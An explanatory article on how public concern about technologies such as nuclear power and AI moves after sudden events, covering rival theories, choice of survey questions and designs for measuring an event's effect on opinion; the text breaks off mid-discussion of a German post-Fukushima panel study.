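# How public opinion about new technologies moves after a sudden event, and how to forecast it for AI

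## What a salience shock is and what can follow it

In public-opinion research, salience is how much attention the public and the media give a subject at a given time. A salience shock is an event that sharply raises a technology's salience within days or weeks. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) were salience shocks for nuclear power, and the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was one for artificial intelligence (AI). Scandals can also be salience shocks, as can capability jumps, which are AI releases or results that visibly do what the public thought AI could not do. Opinion may change quickly after any of these events, but whether the change will last is harder to forecast than the change itself.

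After a shock, public concern can persist or fade. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share had risen to 52% by August 2023 (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*), and the Pew Research Center, which asks the question, still found 52% in June 2026. In Japan, researchers who surveyed the same people repeatedly after Fukushima found that anxiety about contaminated food declined over nine years. The comparison is loose because the Japanese question was about a single danger in the respondent's own food, while the American question asks people to weigh concern against excitement about a whole technology.

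### Attention, concern, support, regulation and use

Arguments about whether a shock "lasted" often go wrong because the two sides are using different measures. Attention is what people and newsrooms are looking at, and researchers track it by counting news stories or web searches, or by asking people to name the country's most important problem. From here on, concern means the share of respondents to a stated survey question who say they are worried or see more risk than benefit. Support is willingness to see the technology built, sold or paid for. Someone can worry about nuclear reactors and still support them because the alternatives look worse. Demand for regulation is separate from support, since many people who like flying also want strict rules for airlines. Use is what people actually do with the technology.

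Each of these can change without the others changing. Support for regulating AI rose from 57% to 66% in the United States between 2020 and 2022, and from 66% to 80% in the United Kingdom, before ChatGPT was released, according to a survey series that Dreksler and colleagues cite. But in January 2023, 73% of Americans thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same share as in April 2015. In their review of earlier research in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) note that opposition to nuclear power strengthened in Europe after Chernobyl, but only a minority of people reported changing what they ate.

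Forecasters therefore have to specify which measure they are predicting before they give a number. The theories below also differ in subject, with one about attention, another about opposition, and another about how serious people think a risk is. This explains some of their apparent disagreement, but not all of it.

### Five trajectories

A trajectory is the path that a survey measure follows in the months and years after a shock. The table shows five trajectories, which cover most of the distinctions a forecaster needs to make. Its numbers are invented for illustration. They give the percentage of people who are concerned, starting from 40% in every case, and the last row assumes two parties of equal size.

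| Trajectory | Before | One month after | One year after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 40 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Fading | 40 | 52 | 45 | 41 |
| Step to a new level | 40 | 52 | 51 | 52 |
| Continued growth | 40 | 46 | 52 | 60 |
| Division into camps | 40 (party A 40, party B 40) | 46 (A 50, B 42) | 46 (A 56, B 36) | 46 (A 60, B 32) |

Several of these rows differ in their retained share, which is the fraction of the first change that remains at a later date. In the fading row, the first change is 12 points, of which 5 remain after a year (a retained share of 42%) and 1 after three years (8%). In the step row, the retained share is 92% after a year and 100% after three. With continued growth, it exceeds 100%. In the American figures above, concern about AI had risen 14 points by August 2023 and the whole increase remained in June 2026, which fits the step pattern.

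Detecting division requires the party gap (the difference between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer) as well as the overall share. In the last row, the overall share rises by 6 points and stays there, which on its own would look like a modest step. But the party gap has grown from zero to 28 points, and party B's supporters are less concerned than before the shock.

Real series are harder to classify than invented ones. The figure on thinking machines and jobs was 73% in two readings almost eight years apart. That looks like no response, but readings so far apart would miss a rise and fall in between, and the second came only two months after ChatGPT's release. The share of American adults worried about automation of their own type of work rose from 23% in 2021 to 31% in early 2025. With only two points, we can't tell whether that was continued growth or a step.

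An existing trend makes an event's effect harder to measure. American opinion had been turning against nuclear power since the mid-1970s, and Bauer and colleagues argue that Three Mile Island reinforced this shift rather than started it. When concern is already rising, a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the event's effect because it includes changes that would have happened anyway. A temporary jump that fades back to a rising trend can then be mistaken for a permanent one.

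Forecasting is difficult mainly because a forecaster cannot tell fading from a step using the first poll after an event. In the table, both are at 52% one month after the shock, so the forecaster has to rely on past cases or a theory of why concern should hold or fall.

### Rival accounts of what comes next

The best-known case for fading is an essay by the American economist Anthony Downs on the surge of interest in pollution around 1970. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

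1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists, and some experts may be alarmed, but the public is looking elsewhere.
2. Dramatic events bring alarmed discovery, along with a euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise the cost. A real solution would take a great deal of money and would also take something away from those who benefit from the present arrangement, often millions of them. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, and people keep buying cars.
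4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and some are bored. By then a newer issue is usually in its own stage of discovery.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue drifts into a long limbo of lesser attention and occasional revivals.

Downs did not expect attention to return fully to its starting point. Agencies and programmes created in response to the alarm tend to outlast it, as the Office of Economic Opportunity outlasted the peak of public interest in poverty. Problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and general concern on average than problems the public has yet to discover. A forecaster who follows Downs should predict that attention will fall most of the way to its old baseline but stay above it.

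Downs applied the cycle only to problems that meet three conditions. First, most people do not suffer from the problem directly (the sufferers are usually under 15% of the population). Second, it arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, it has no exciting qualities or has lost them. AI fits the second condition fairly well. It would stop fitting the first if job losses reached a large part of the workforce, and the third if startling releases kept arriving every few months. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who similarly said that journalists covering mass shootings move on to fresher stories unless new events keep drawing them back.

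Attention that stayed near its peak for years without fresh events, on a problem that met all three of Downs's conditions, would count against him. If attention declined before people had any idea of the cost of solving the problem, his prediction might survive but his explanation would suffer, because only boredom and competing news could have caused the decline. Steady concern while attention fell would be much weaker evidence against him, since his stages mainly describe attention. Downs let the stages vary in length, so almost any series can look like an unfinished cycle, and a fair test has to fix the period in advance.

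Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events with minor physical consequences sometimes produce enormous reactions. They thought it likely that nobody would die from the radiation released at Three Mile Island, yet the accident brought stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition. In their explanation, information about an event first passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, agencies, news media, activist groups and circles of friends, each of which strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. Amplification depends on the volume of information, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols are attached to it. Society then responds, and the response leads to effects such as new rules, lawsuits, lost sales and lasting mental images, which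 set off further rounds of reaction. For example, when Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption fell by over 25%, and the French producers who had at first celebrated the recall lost sales too.

Some experimental evidence supports the transmission stage. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe work by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the message changed in ways that increased the perceived risk. A chain of volunteers is very different from a national public, but the result suggests that amplification can happen without journalists.

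The framework is seriously weak as a forecasting tool because it can accommodate nearly every trajectory. Lasting images would produce a step, and repeated rounds of effects would produce continued growth. When social groups take up a risk as a cause, views polarise and people interpret later news according to the side they have taken, which would produce division. The process can also run in reverse, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. For example, the public took little interest in indoor radon or in driving without seat belts, though both were well-documented hazards. Kasperson and colleagues described their work as a "fledgling conceptual framework" and said time would show whether a full theory could predict public responses. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still called it a conceptual framework 24 years later.

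The framework does imply that shocks that leave behind new rules, organised opponents or a stigma should have a higher retained share than equally prominent shocks that leave none of these. If persistence across many cases turned out to be unrelated to these effects, the framework would be much less useful.

In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur made a claim that is far easier to refute, that opposition to a technology grows with the amount of media coverage, more or less regardless of whether the coverage is hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted a later statement of the idea, that opposition "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". If Mazur is right, opposition should fade at about the same pace as coverage. Even admiring coverage should raise opposition, so a celebrated AI release would reduce support for the technology. It would count against the claim if opposition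 held steady while coverage collapsed, or if coverage surged and opposition did not rise.

The evidence for Mazur's hypothesis is weaker than its reputation suggests. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur had measured public reaction only indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. These are the actions of a small, committed group, and they may follow the news closely even when wider public opinion does not. Gutteling then compared media content with public reactions to modern biotechnology in a single research design and found no support for the hypothesis. Three Mile Island also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the accident strengthened the case against nuclear power in the United States while favourable opinion surged in France and Sweden.

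Other research suggests that the content of coverage and who is speaking also matter. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that the content of network television news accounted for a high proportion of the changes in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts moved opinion toward their own positions, while special interest groups tended to move it away from theirs. The volume of coverage probably still matters, but by multiplying the effect of its content. Mazur's claim that opposition rises and falls with coverage is also in tension with a remark by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, repeated by Kasperson and colleagues, that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. If Weinberg was right, opposition should rise when coverage increases but not fall when coverage declines.

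In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic, one of Kasperson's co-authors, traced much of the difference in how people see hazards to two clusters of qualities in the hazards themselves. Dread covers a sense of having no control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to do their harm and poorly understood by science. Together they help explain an event's signal value, Slovic's term for what people infer from the event about future dangers. In the standard example, from Kasperson and colleagues, a train wreck that kills many people may disturb society little because everyone understands trains, whereas a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may alarm the whole country if it suggests that nobody is in control.

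On Slovic's account, the size of the first change depends more on the kind of technology than on the number of victims. A capability jump can therefore cause alarm without hurting anyone, if people take it to mean that the developers do not understand what they have built. The account is less definite about how long the change lasts. Concern should ease as a technology becomes familiar and seems manageable, but direct experience can alarm people as well as reassure them. Kasperson and colleagues contrast driving, which mostly reassures, with tornadoes and floods, which alarm. It would be evidence against Slovic's account if a minor mishap in a dreaded and unfamiliar technology left opinion unchanged despite wide publicity, or if concern kept rising among people who know the technology well and feel in control of it.

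The most useful disagreement among these accounts is over what would happen if, two years after one capability jump, another received just as much coverage. Mazur would expect about as much added opposition as the first time. Zucker (1978) argued in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* that news sways opinion most when people have little direct contact with an issue and it has not been prominent for long, which is a reason to expect less added opposition the second time. Slovic would expect little change if the new release looked like more of the same, but a large change if it showed that the danger was of a different kind from what people had supposed. Downs would expect attention to rise again from a higher baseline and then decline again. Kasperson and colleagues would expect the outcome to depend on the lasting effects of the first shock, because people who had already taken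 sides would interpret the second one accordingly.

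## Choosing the survey question to forecast

Nobody can score a forecast unless it names one question, one pollster, one population and one date. The rival accounts above make predictions about "concern" or "opposition", but no survey measures either in general. In 2026, the share of Americans who were worried about AI or expected harm from it was 39%, 52%, 55% or 80%, depending on who asked and how. A forecast that concern would pass 60% by the following summer was already true on the 80% measure and far from true on the 39% measure.

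The choice of question affects the direction of change as well as the level. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed mostly the same people twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within sampling error.

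The population matters because opinions differ between groups. In the summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. The date should be when the interviews took place rather than when the results were published. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans its main AI question in the last week of June and was still publishing results from that survey in September, when a new AI release could already have changed people's minds.

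### Worry, harm, regulation or importance

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults conducted in March. Eighty percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it, and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The 80% figure has little room to rise after a shock, so a forecaster who wants to use the concern question would do better to predict the "very concerned" share, which was 38%.

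The measures also move by different amounts. Since April 2025, the share expecting more harm than good had risen by 11 points, but the share who thought the government was doing too little had risen by only 5.

People worry much less about losing their own jobs to AI than about job losses across the country. In the same poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers in a Gallup poll worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. A forecast about "fear of losing jobs to AI" could refer to either the national or the personal question, and the results differ by about 40 points.

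Questions about importance give the lowest numbers. Every month Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers. Fewer than half a percent named the advancement of computers or technology in July 2026 (Gallup, 2026), and 1% did in September (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). The question measures salience, so the figure leaves out people who worry about AI but think inflation or poor leadership is a bigger problem. Gallup may also classify some answers about AI layoffs as unemployment. The series would suit a forecast of whether AI will become a leading national issue, but it is almost useless for tracking concern, which can change a great deal while this figure stays at 1% or less.

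Even within one kind of measure, the result depends on what the question names. In a Fox News poll described in *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025), 50% of American voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% thought it was good for society in general. In an NBC News poll covered by The Washington Times (2026), 57% of registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 46% viewed it negatively.

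The way a pollster introduces a technology can also affect the answers. Interviewers for the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* asked about genetically modified (GM) food in general and also about apple trees given a disease-resistance gene from another species, such as a bacterium. Both involve the same technique. Among people with an opinion, 27% agreed that GM food should be encouraged, and about a third agreed that the apples should be. (The report's table gives 33% for the apples and its text gives 37%. The text is probably wrong, because the answers in the report's chart work out at about 34%, and 37% is the table's figure for people who thought the apples were safe to eat.) The gap was much wider on the environment, with 30% thinking GM food would do it no harm and 55% thinking the same of the apples.

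Before asking about the apples, interviewers had explained that the trees would need less pesticide and the fruit would carry minimal residues. The researchers suspected that this had suggested a benefit. They also thought that GM food might have become stigmatised, so that mentioning it put people off. They could not separate these explanations because the label and the described benefit changed together. Doing so requires a split ballot, in which random halves of the sample hear different versions of the question. The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, used one from 1991 to 2005 to compare "biotechnology" with "genetic engineering", then merged the two terms into a single phrase in 2010.

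### Middle options

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys, all based on random samples. In one, an Ipsos poll from October 2026, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The table shows the other four, including the harm question from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

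| Survey (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good overall | 39% | 52% | 9% | Not given |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 11% |

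Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. In the table, the negative share ranges from 39% to 55%, while the positive share varies more, from 9% to 34%. The positive share is highest in the Quinnipiac survey, the only one of the four without a middle option. People who lean slightly positive seem more likely to choose the middle than people who lean negative. But Quinnipiac also asked about day-to-day life, which may have raised its positive share, because the Fox News poll suggests that people answer more positively about AI in that context.

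Not every poll leans negative. In Napolitan News Service's December *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), 41% thought that AI programs "like ChatGPT" were good for America and 40% thought they were bad. Naming a familiar product may have made the answers more favorable. But "good" had led by 20 points on the same question five months earlier, so a forecaster who chose this question would have had a much more volatile series to predict.

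A middle option also changes how much opinion appears to move after a shock. When concern rose in Pew's surveys between December 2022 and August 2023, the middle group shrank from 46% to 36% and the excited group from 15% to 10%. Without a middle option, many of the people who moved to the concerned side might already have picked it in 2022, and the rise would have looked smaller.

### Don't-knows

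Some pollsters keep people without an opinion in the total, while others drop them and recalculate. When the European Commission asked whether GM food should be encouraged, 23% of all respondents agreed, 61% disagreed and 16% didn't know. Dropping the don't-knows leaves 84% of the sample, so support becomes 23 ÷ 84, or 27%, and opposition 61 ÷ 84, or 73%. Support rises by 4 points and opposition by 12 without anyone changing their mind. The two versions are easy to mix up. The survey report's text gives 27% in support and 57% opposed for 2010, but its chart shows those as the 2005 figures with don't-knows included.

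Dropping don't-knows can also change the apparent size of a shock. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, which is 8 points instead of 11. The 11-point rise includes people who formed an opinion for the first time, which a shock can cause, so the whole sample is usually the better base for a forecast.

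More people tend to say they don't know when the pollster offers that answer. Pew's concern question has no "not sure" option, and only 1% gave no answer in June 2026. That month the Pew Research Center (2026) also asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. This question offered "not sure", and 33% chose it. Some of the difference must come from the second question being harder.

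The two pollsters' questions about jobs make a fairer comparison. Pew offered a "not sure" option and Quinnipiac did not. Among Pew's respondents, 14% were unsure and 10% expected little difference in the number of jobs. Among Quinnipiac's, about 5% gave no opinion and 18% expected little difference. The share expecting fewer jobs was almost the same, at 71% and 70%. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn mainly people who would otherwise have expected little difference, so including it may not much affect a forecast of the share expecting fewer jobs.

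### Who answers, and how

Pollsters choose people by chance for a random-sample survey, for example from lists of addresses or by dialling random telephone numbers, whereas anyone can sign up to an opt-in panel. In an extreme example from Roser, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked the same question on its randomly recruited panel. Such errors are probably worst for rare opinions, because a few careless or joking respondents can make a tiny share several times larger, and should matter less when the public is more evenly divided.

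An opt-in series may still track change reasonably well if the panel's bias stays steady, and forecasters often have little choice but to use one. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, yet still listed a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. YouGov, which polls a volunteer panel, has asked working Americans about the automation of their own jobs since 2021 and now updates the results twice a year. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes this series as one of the few sources for studying trends.

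A change in interview method can shift survey results even when people's opinions or memories haven't changed. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether they remember where they were when they heard about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2016, 91% of those interviewed by telephone said yes. On the web, 84% said yes in 2021 and 83% in 2026. Most of the seven-point drop between 2016 and 2021 probably came from the move to the web and a slight change of wording, since the figure fell only one point in the next five years. Pew prints the telephone figures as a separate trend, and the Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2025) poll similarly marks its comparisons with older telephone surveys.

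Such differences arise partly because web and telephone respondents do not get identical questions. In its AI survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) tells telephone interviewers to accept "don't know" but not to read it out, while web respondents who are unsure can only leave the question blank. Pew's panel was entirely online until June 2024 and has included some telephone interviews since. Concern about AI was 52% in the last survey before this change and 51% in the first one after it, so the change had no visible effect.

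### Changes of wording and false shocks

Pew also changed its wording after the first survey. In November 2021 it explained that AI computer programs learn tasks that people typically do, such as "recognizing speech or pictures", and then asked about the increased use of such programs. By December 2022 it had dropped the explanation and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Concern was 37% before the change and 38% after, and Pew publishes the results as one trend. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the new wording could have lowered measured concern and offset a real rise. A cautious forecaster would start the series in December 2022.

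Splicing, which means joining one pollster's series to another's, is riskier because a difference between two questions can look like a change in opinion. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, and in 2026, 52% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about it. Joining these two figures would show concern rising by 21 points in a year, although Gallup's own series rose by only 8 points over that year and Pew's by 2.

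Subtracting a fixed amount from one series doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between the series changes. Pew's figure was 12 points above Gallup's in 2023, 19 points above it in 2025 and 13 points above it in 2026. The gap widened in 2025 because the share seeing more harm in Gallup's survey had fallen nine points since 2023, as Bentley-Gallup (2025) reported, while Pew's measure had barely moved. Subtracting the 2023 gap from Pew's 2025 figure would have given an estimate of 38% for Gallup, which found 31%. The surveys in Roser's comparison agree about which side is larger, but pollsters can still disagree about how far opinion has moved.

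A series is fit to forecast if it passes these tests:

- The pollster publishes the full wording, the answer options and the interview dates.
- There are at least four readings with the same wording and options. Pew has five since December 2022.
- The interview method has stayed the same, or the results show no break where it changed.
- The sample is random, or the opt-in panel has recruited and weighted its members in the same way throughout.
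- The pollster reports don't-knows, so that anyone can recalculate the percentages with or without them.
- The latest figure is far enough from 0% and 100% to move in either direction.
- The pollster is likely to ask the question again before the forecast's date.

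## Measuring how much an event changed opinion

A reliable series can show that opinion moved around the time of an event, but something else may have moved it. To measure the event's effect, researchers compare what people thought afterwards with what they would have thought without the event. Surveys can't measure the latter, so researchers need a stand-in. The five designs below use different stand-ins and are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

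### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The cheapest method is to ask people, after the event, whether it made them more or less worried. The answers are accurate only if people know what they would have thought without the event and answer the question as the pollster meant it. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) collected nearly 200 such questions from American polls in 2017 and 2018, and showed that the questions exaggerate change. In one poll of 575 Alabama voters, 29% said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate, had made them more likely to support him. They probably meant that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, meaning that people asked about a change in their opinion instead report their current opinion.

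If that explanation is right, people should report less change once they have had a chance to state their opinion. *Errata*, a note of corrections to the paper, reports an experiment that used comments by the special counsel Robert Mueller. When asked about change straight away, 68% of Democrats reported some, compared with 55% of those who had first given their current opinion. Change questions also gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 comparisons with randomised experiments.

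If the changes people report match their existing loyalties, the question has probably measured those loyalties rather than the event's effect. For example, long-standing critics of AI might say a new release made them "more worried", while enthusiasts say it made them "less worried".

Graham and Coppock prefer to ask people for their current opinion and then ask what it would have been if they had not known about the event. This two-step version got the direction wrong in 3 of the 20 comparisons. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared it with a direct question after a new COVID variant appeared. When asked directly about change, 39% of people said they were more concerned, against 17% with the two-step version. The 17% may be too low, because people tend to remember their old views as closer to their current ones than they were. In polls after Fukushima, however, people's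 recollections overstated how far opinion had moved.

### Two surveys, before and after

Comparing surveys taken before and after the event, with the earlier one as the baseline, avoids relying on respondents' memory of their earlier views. In one such design, the repeated cross-section, the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time.

Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, divide the possible bias in comparing surveys from before and after an event into four parts. Different kinds of people may answer the second survey. Other things may have changed opinion in the meantime. People may have expected the event and adjusted their views before it happened, as may happen when an AI company announces a release in advance. Finally, the event may change how honestly or carefully people answer. Pollsters often set quotas for age, sex and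 so on to address the first problem, but Bertoli and colleagues prove that quotas can increase the total bias as well as reduce it.

The longer the gap between two surveys, the more causes besides the event can contribute to the difference between them. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes two surveys on either side of ChatGPT's release. *The Changing Perception Of Generative AI* dates them to March 2021 and April 2023, with about 500 people in each. Any difference between them includes the effects of everything else that changed American opinion in those 25 months. Two surveys can't reveal a trend that began before the event, so the simplest check is to find a third, earlier survey. Comparing the age, education and party of the two samples also helps.

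Even perfect random samples of an unchanged public will differ by chance. The standard error of the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, from samples of n₁ and n₂ people is:

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With 1,000 respondents per wave and both shares near 50%, the standard error of the change between two waves is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points either way. A 3-point rise would be well within that margin.

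Survey planners also need to consider power, the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. For 80% power, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 95% margin of error plus 0.84 for the 80% power). Detecting a 3-point change therefore takes 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.03², or about 4,400 people in each wave. With 1,000 per wave, the power is only about 27%.

| Respondents per wave | Margin of error for the difference | Smallest change detectable with 80% power |
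|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 4,400 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

These figures are for simple random samples. Weighting usually makes estimates less precise, and if it increases their variance by half, the 4,400 becomes more than 6,500.

Sampling error affects the retained share even more, because it is a ratio of two uncertain changes. In the earlier invented example of fading, the retained share was 42% after a year. If each of the three surveys behind that figure had 1,000 respondents, the 95% range would run from about 7% to 74%, so the data would be consistent with either an almost complete return to the old level or a change that had mostly lasted.

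### Interrupted time series

With several readings before the event, researchers can extend the earlier trend and use it as the stand-in. An interrupted time series does this with a single equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

- Yₜ is the share of people concerned in survey number t, with the surveys evenly spaced.
- β₀ is the starting level, where the trend line would be at t = 0.
- β₁ is the trend before the event, in points per survey.
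- Dₜ is 0 for surveys before the event and 1 for surveys after it.
- T is the number of the first survey after the event.
- β₂ is the jump at survey T, measured from where the old trend would have been.
- β₃ is the change in slope after the event. If β₂ is positive, a negative β₃ means that the effect is fading and a positive one means that it is growing.
- εₜ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained, including sampling error.

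Suppose that concern was rising by 1 point a quarter when an event occurred between the fourth and fifth surveys (the numbers are invented):

| Survey | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned (%) | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Old trend (%) | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Here β₀ is 39, β₁ is 1, β₂ is 8 and β₃ is −1. According to the equation, the event added 8 points at first and its effect has been shrinking by a point a quarter, although the percentages alone would look like a lasting 9-point step.

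That conclusion depends on the old trend continuing, which becomes less certain the further ahead researchers extend it. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, the estimated effect would be 8 points, give or take about 5, in the first survey after the event, and 5 points, give or take about 8, by the eighth. A straight line also describes fading poorly in the long run, because a negative β₃ eventually puts concern below the old trend, and the gap then keeps growing. A curve with a half-life, the time it takes for half of the temporary part to disappear, avoids this.

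Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández's *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* lists the main threats to this design as seasonal patterns, errors that carry over from one reading to the next, and other causes that change over time. One check is to rerun the analysis with a false date before the real event. If the equation shows a jump there too, opinion was already changing or the series is too noisy to use. Many AI series are too short for this check. Pew's has only one reading from before ChatGPT, and that reading used different wording, so there is no earlier trend to extend.

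### A survey in the field when the event strikes

Sometimes an event happens partway through a survey. Researchers can then compare people interviewed just before the event with people interviewed just after it. Both groups have answered the same questions for the same pollster, and their interviews can be days apart instead of months.

The comparison assumes that only the event made the later answers different, and that the date of people's interviews is unrelated to their opinions. The second assumption often fails because some people are easier to reach than others. In the 2014 European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed later in at least 17 of 21 countries. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a University of California thesis, argues that geography can cause the same problem. If interviewers finish one region before starting the next, the people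 interviewed before and after the event may also live in different regions.

Muñoz and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Compare the two groups' age, education, region and number of contact attempts.
- Split the interviews from before the event at their midpoint and look for a difference where there should be none.
- Repeat the comparison for the same dates in another year, to rule out a seasonal pattern.
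- Test questions that the event should not have affected.
- See whether more people refused to answer or said they didn't know after the event.

Researchers often don't check whether opinion was already changing before the event. Of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 compared the groups' characteristics, but only 11 inspected the trend before the event and 6 tested a false event date.

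One example is the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction with the French government was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack than among those interviewed before it. But the people interviewed later were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. Keeping only interviews within 20 days of the attack removed most of these differences, and after further adjustment the estimate was 1.07 points. This also cut the sample from 1,867 people to about 300. With two groups of 150, the margin of error on the difference between percentages near 50% would be about 11 points, so an ordinary national poll could miss a substantial rise in concern about AI if researchers narrowed the dates this much.

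The result also includes the effects of whatever the event set off, such as speeches, news coverage and government action. That makes the event's own effect harder to isolate, but a forecaster usually wants the combined effect, since the next poll will measure that too. Bertoli and colleagues count even respondents who haven't heard the news as affected, because they define the treatment as living through the event. This also fits a forecast of national opinion, which has to include those people.

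### Panels

From here on, "panel" means a survey that questions the same people more than once. Pollsters also use the word for a standing pool of people, such as Pew's, from which they may draw different members each time. A panel compares each person's answer with their own earlier one, so a change in who responds cannot produce a false shift among those who answer both times.

Panels also measure change more precisely than separate samples. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.6, the margin of error on the change for 1,000 people falls from 4.4 points to 2.8, and detecting a 3-point change takes about 1,750 people instead of 4,400 per wave. Only a panel shows how many individuals changed their minds. Concern could stay at 52% while a tenth of the public became worried and another tenth stopped worrying.

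Researchers using a panel must still assume that nothing else moved opinion between the interviews. They must also assume that the people who drop out resemble those who stay, and that taking the first survey doesn't affect answers to the second. They can test for selective dropout by comparing the first-survey answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed. They can check whether repeated questioning has changed the answers by asking a fresh sample the same question at the time of the second survey.

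Bertoli and colleagues simulated a panel in which the true effect averaged 5 points on a 100-point scale and 20% of people repeated their old answers. This repetition reduces the measured effect to about 4 points. People are more likely to repeat their answers when the surveys are close together, but spacing the surveys out gives other events more time to affect the results.

For events with a known date, such as a scheduled AI launch, Bertoli and colleagues propose a compromise in which each person takes two different surveys, one before the event and one after, in random order. Nobody answers the same question twice, and the people who answer a given survey before the event should still be similar to those who answer it after. In their simulations, this design did better than an ordinary panel once the sample reached about 3,500, assuming that 20% of panel members repeated their earlier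 answers. With smaller samples, the panel did better because it was more precise.

### Germany after Fukushima

The best design is often a panel survey that happens to be interviewing people when the event occurs. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) also explores this combination. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) uses it to study German reactions to Fukushima, with data from Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews about 20,000 people every year. Roughly half of the 10,089 people in the main analysis gave their 2011 interviews before the accident on 11 March, and the rest gave theirs afterwards. All of them had also answered in 2010.

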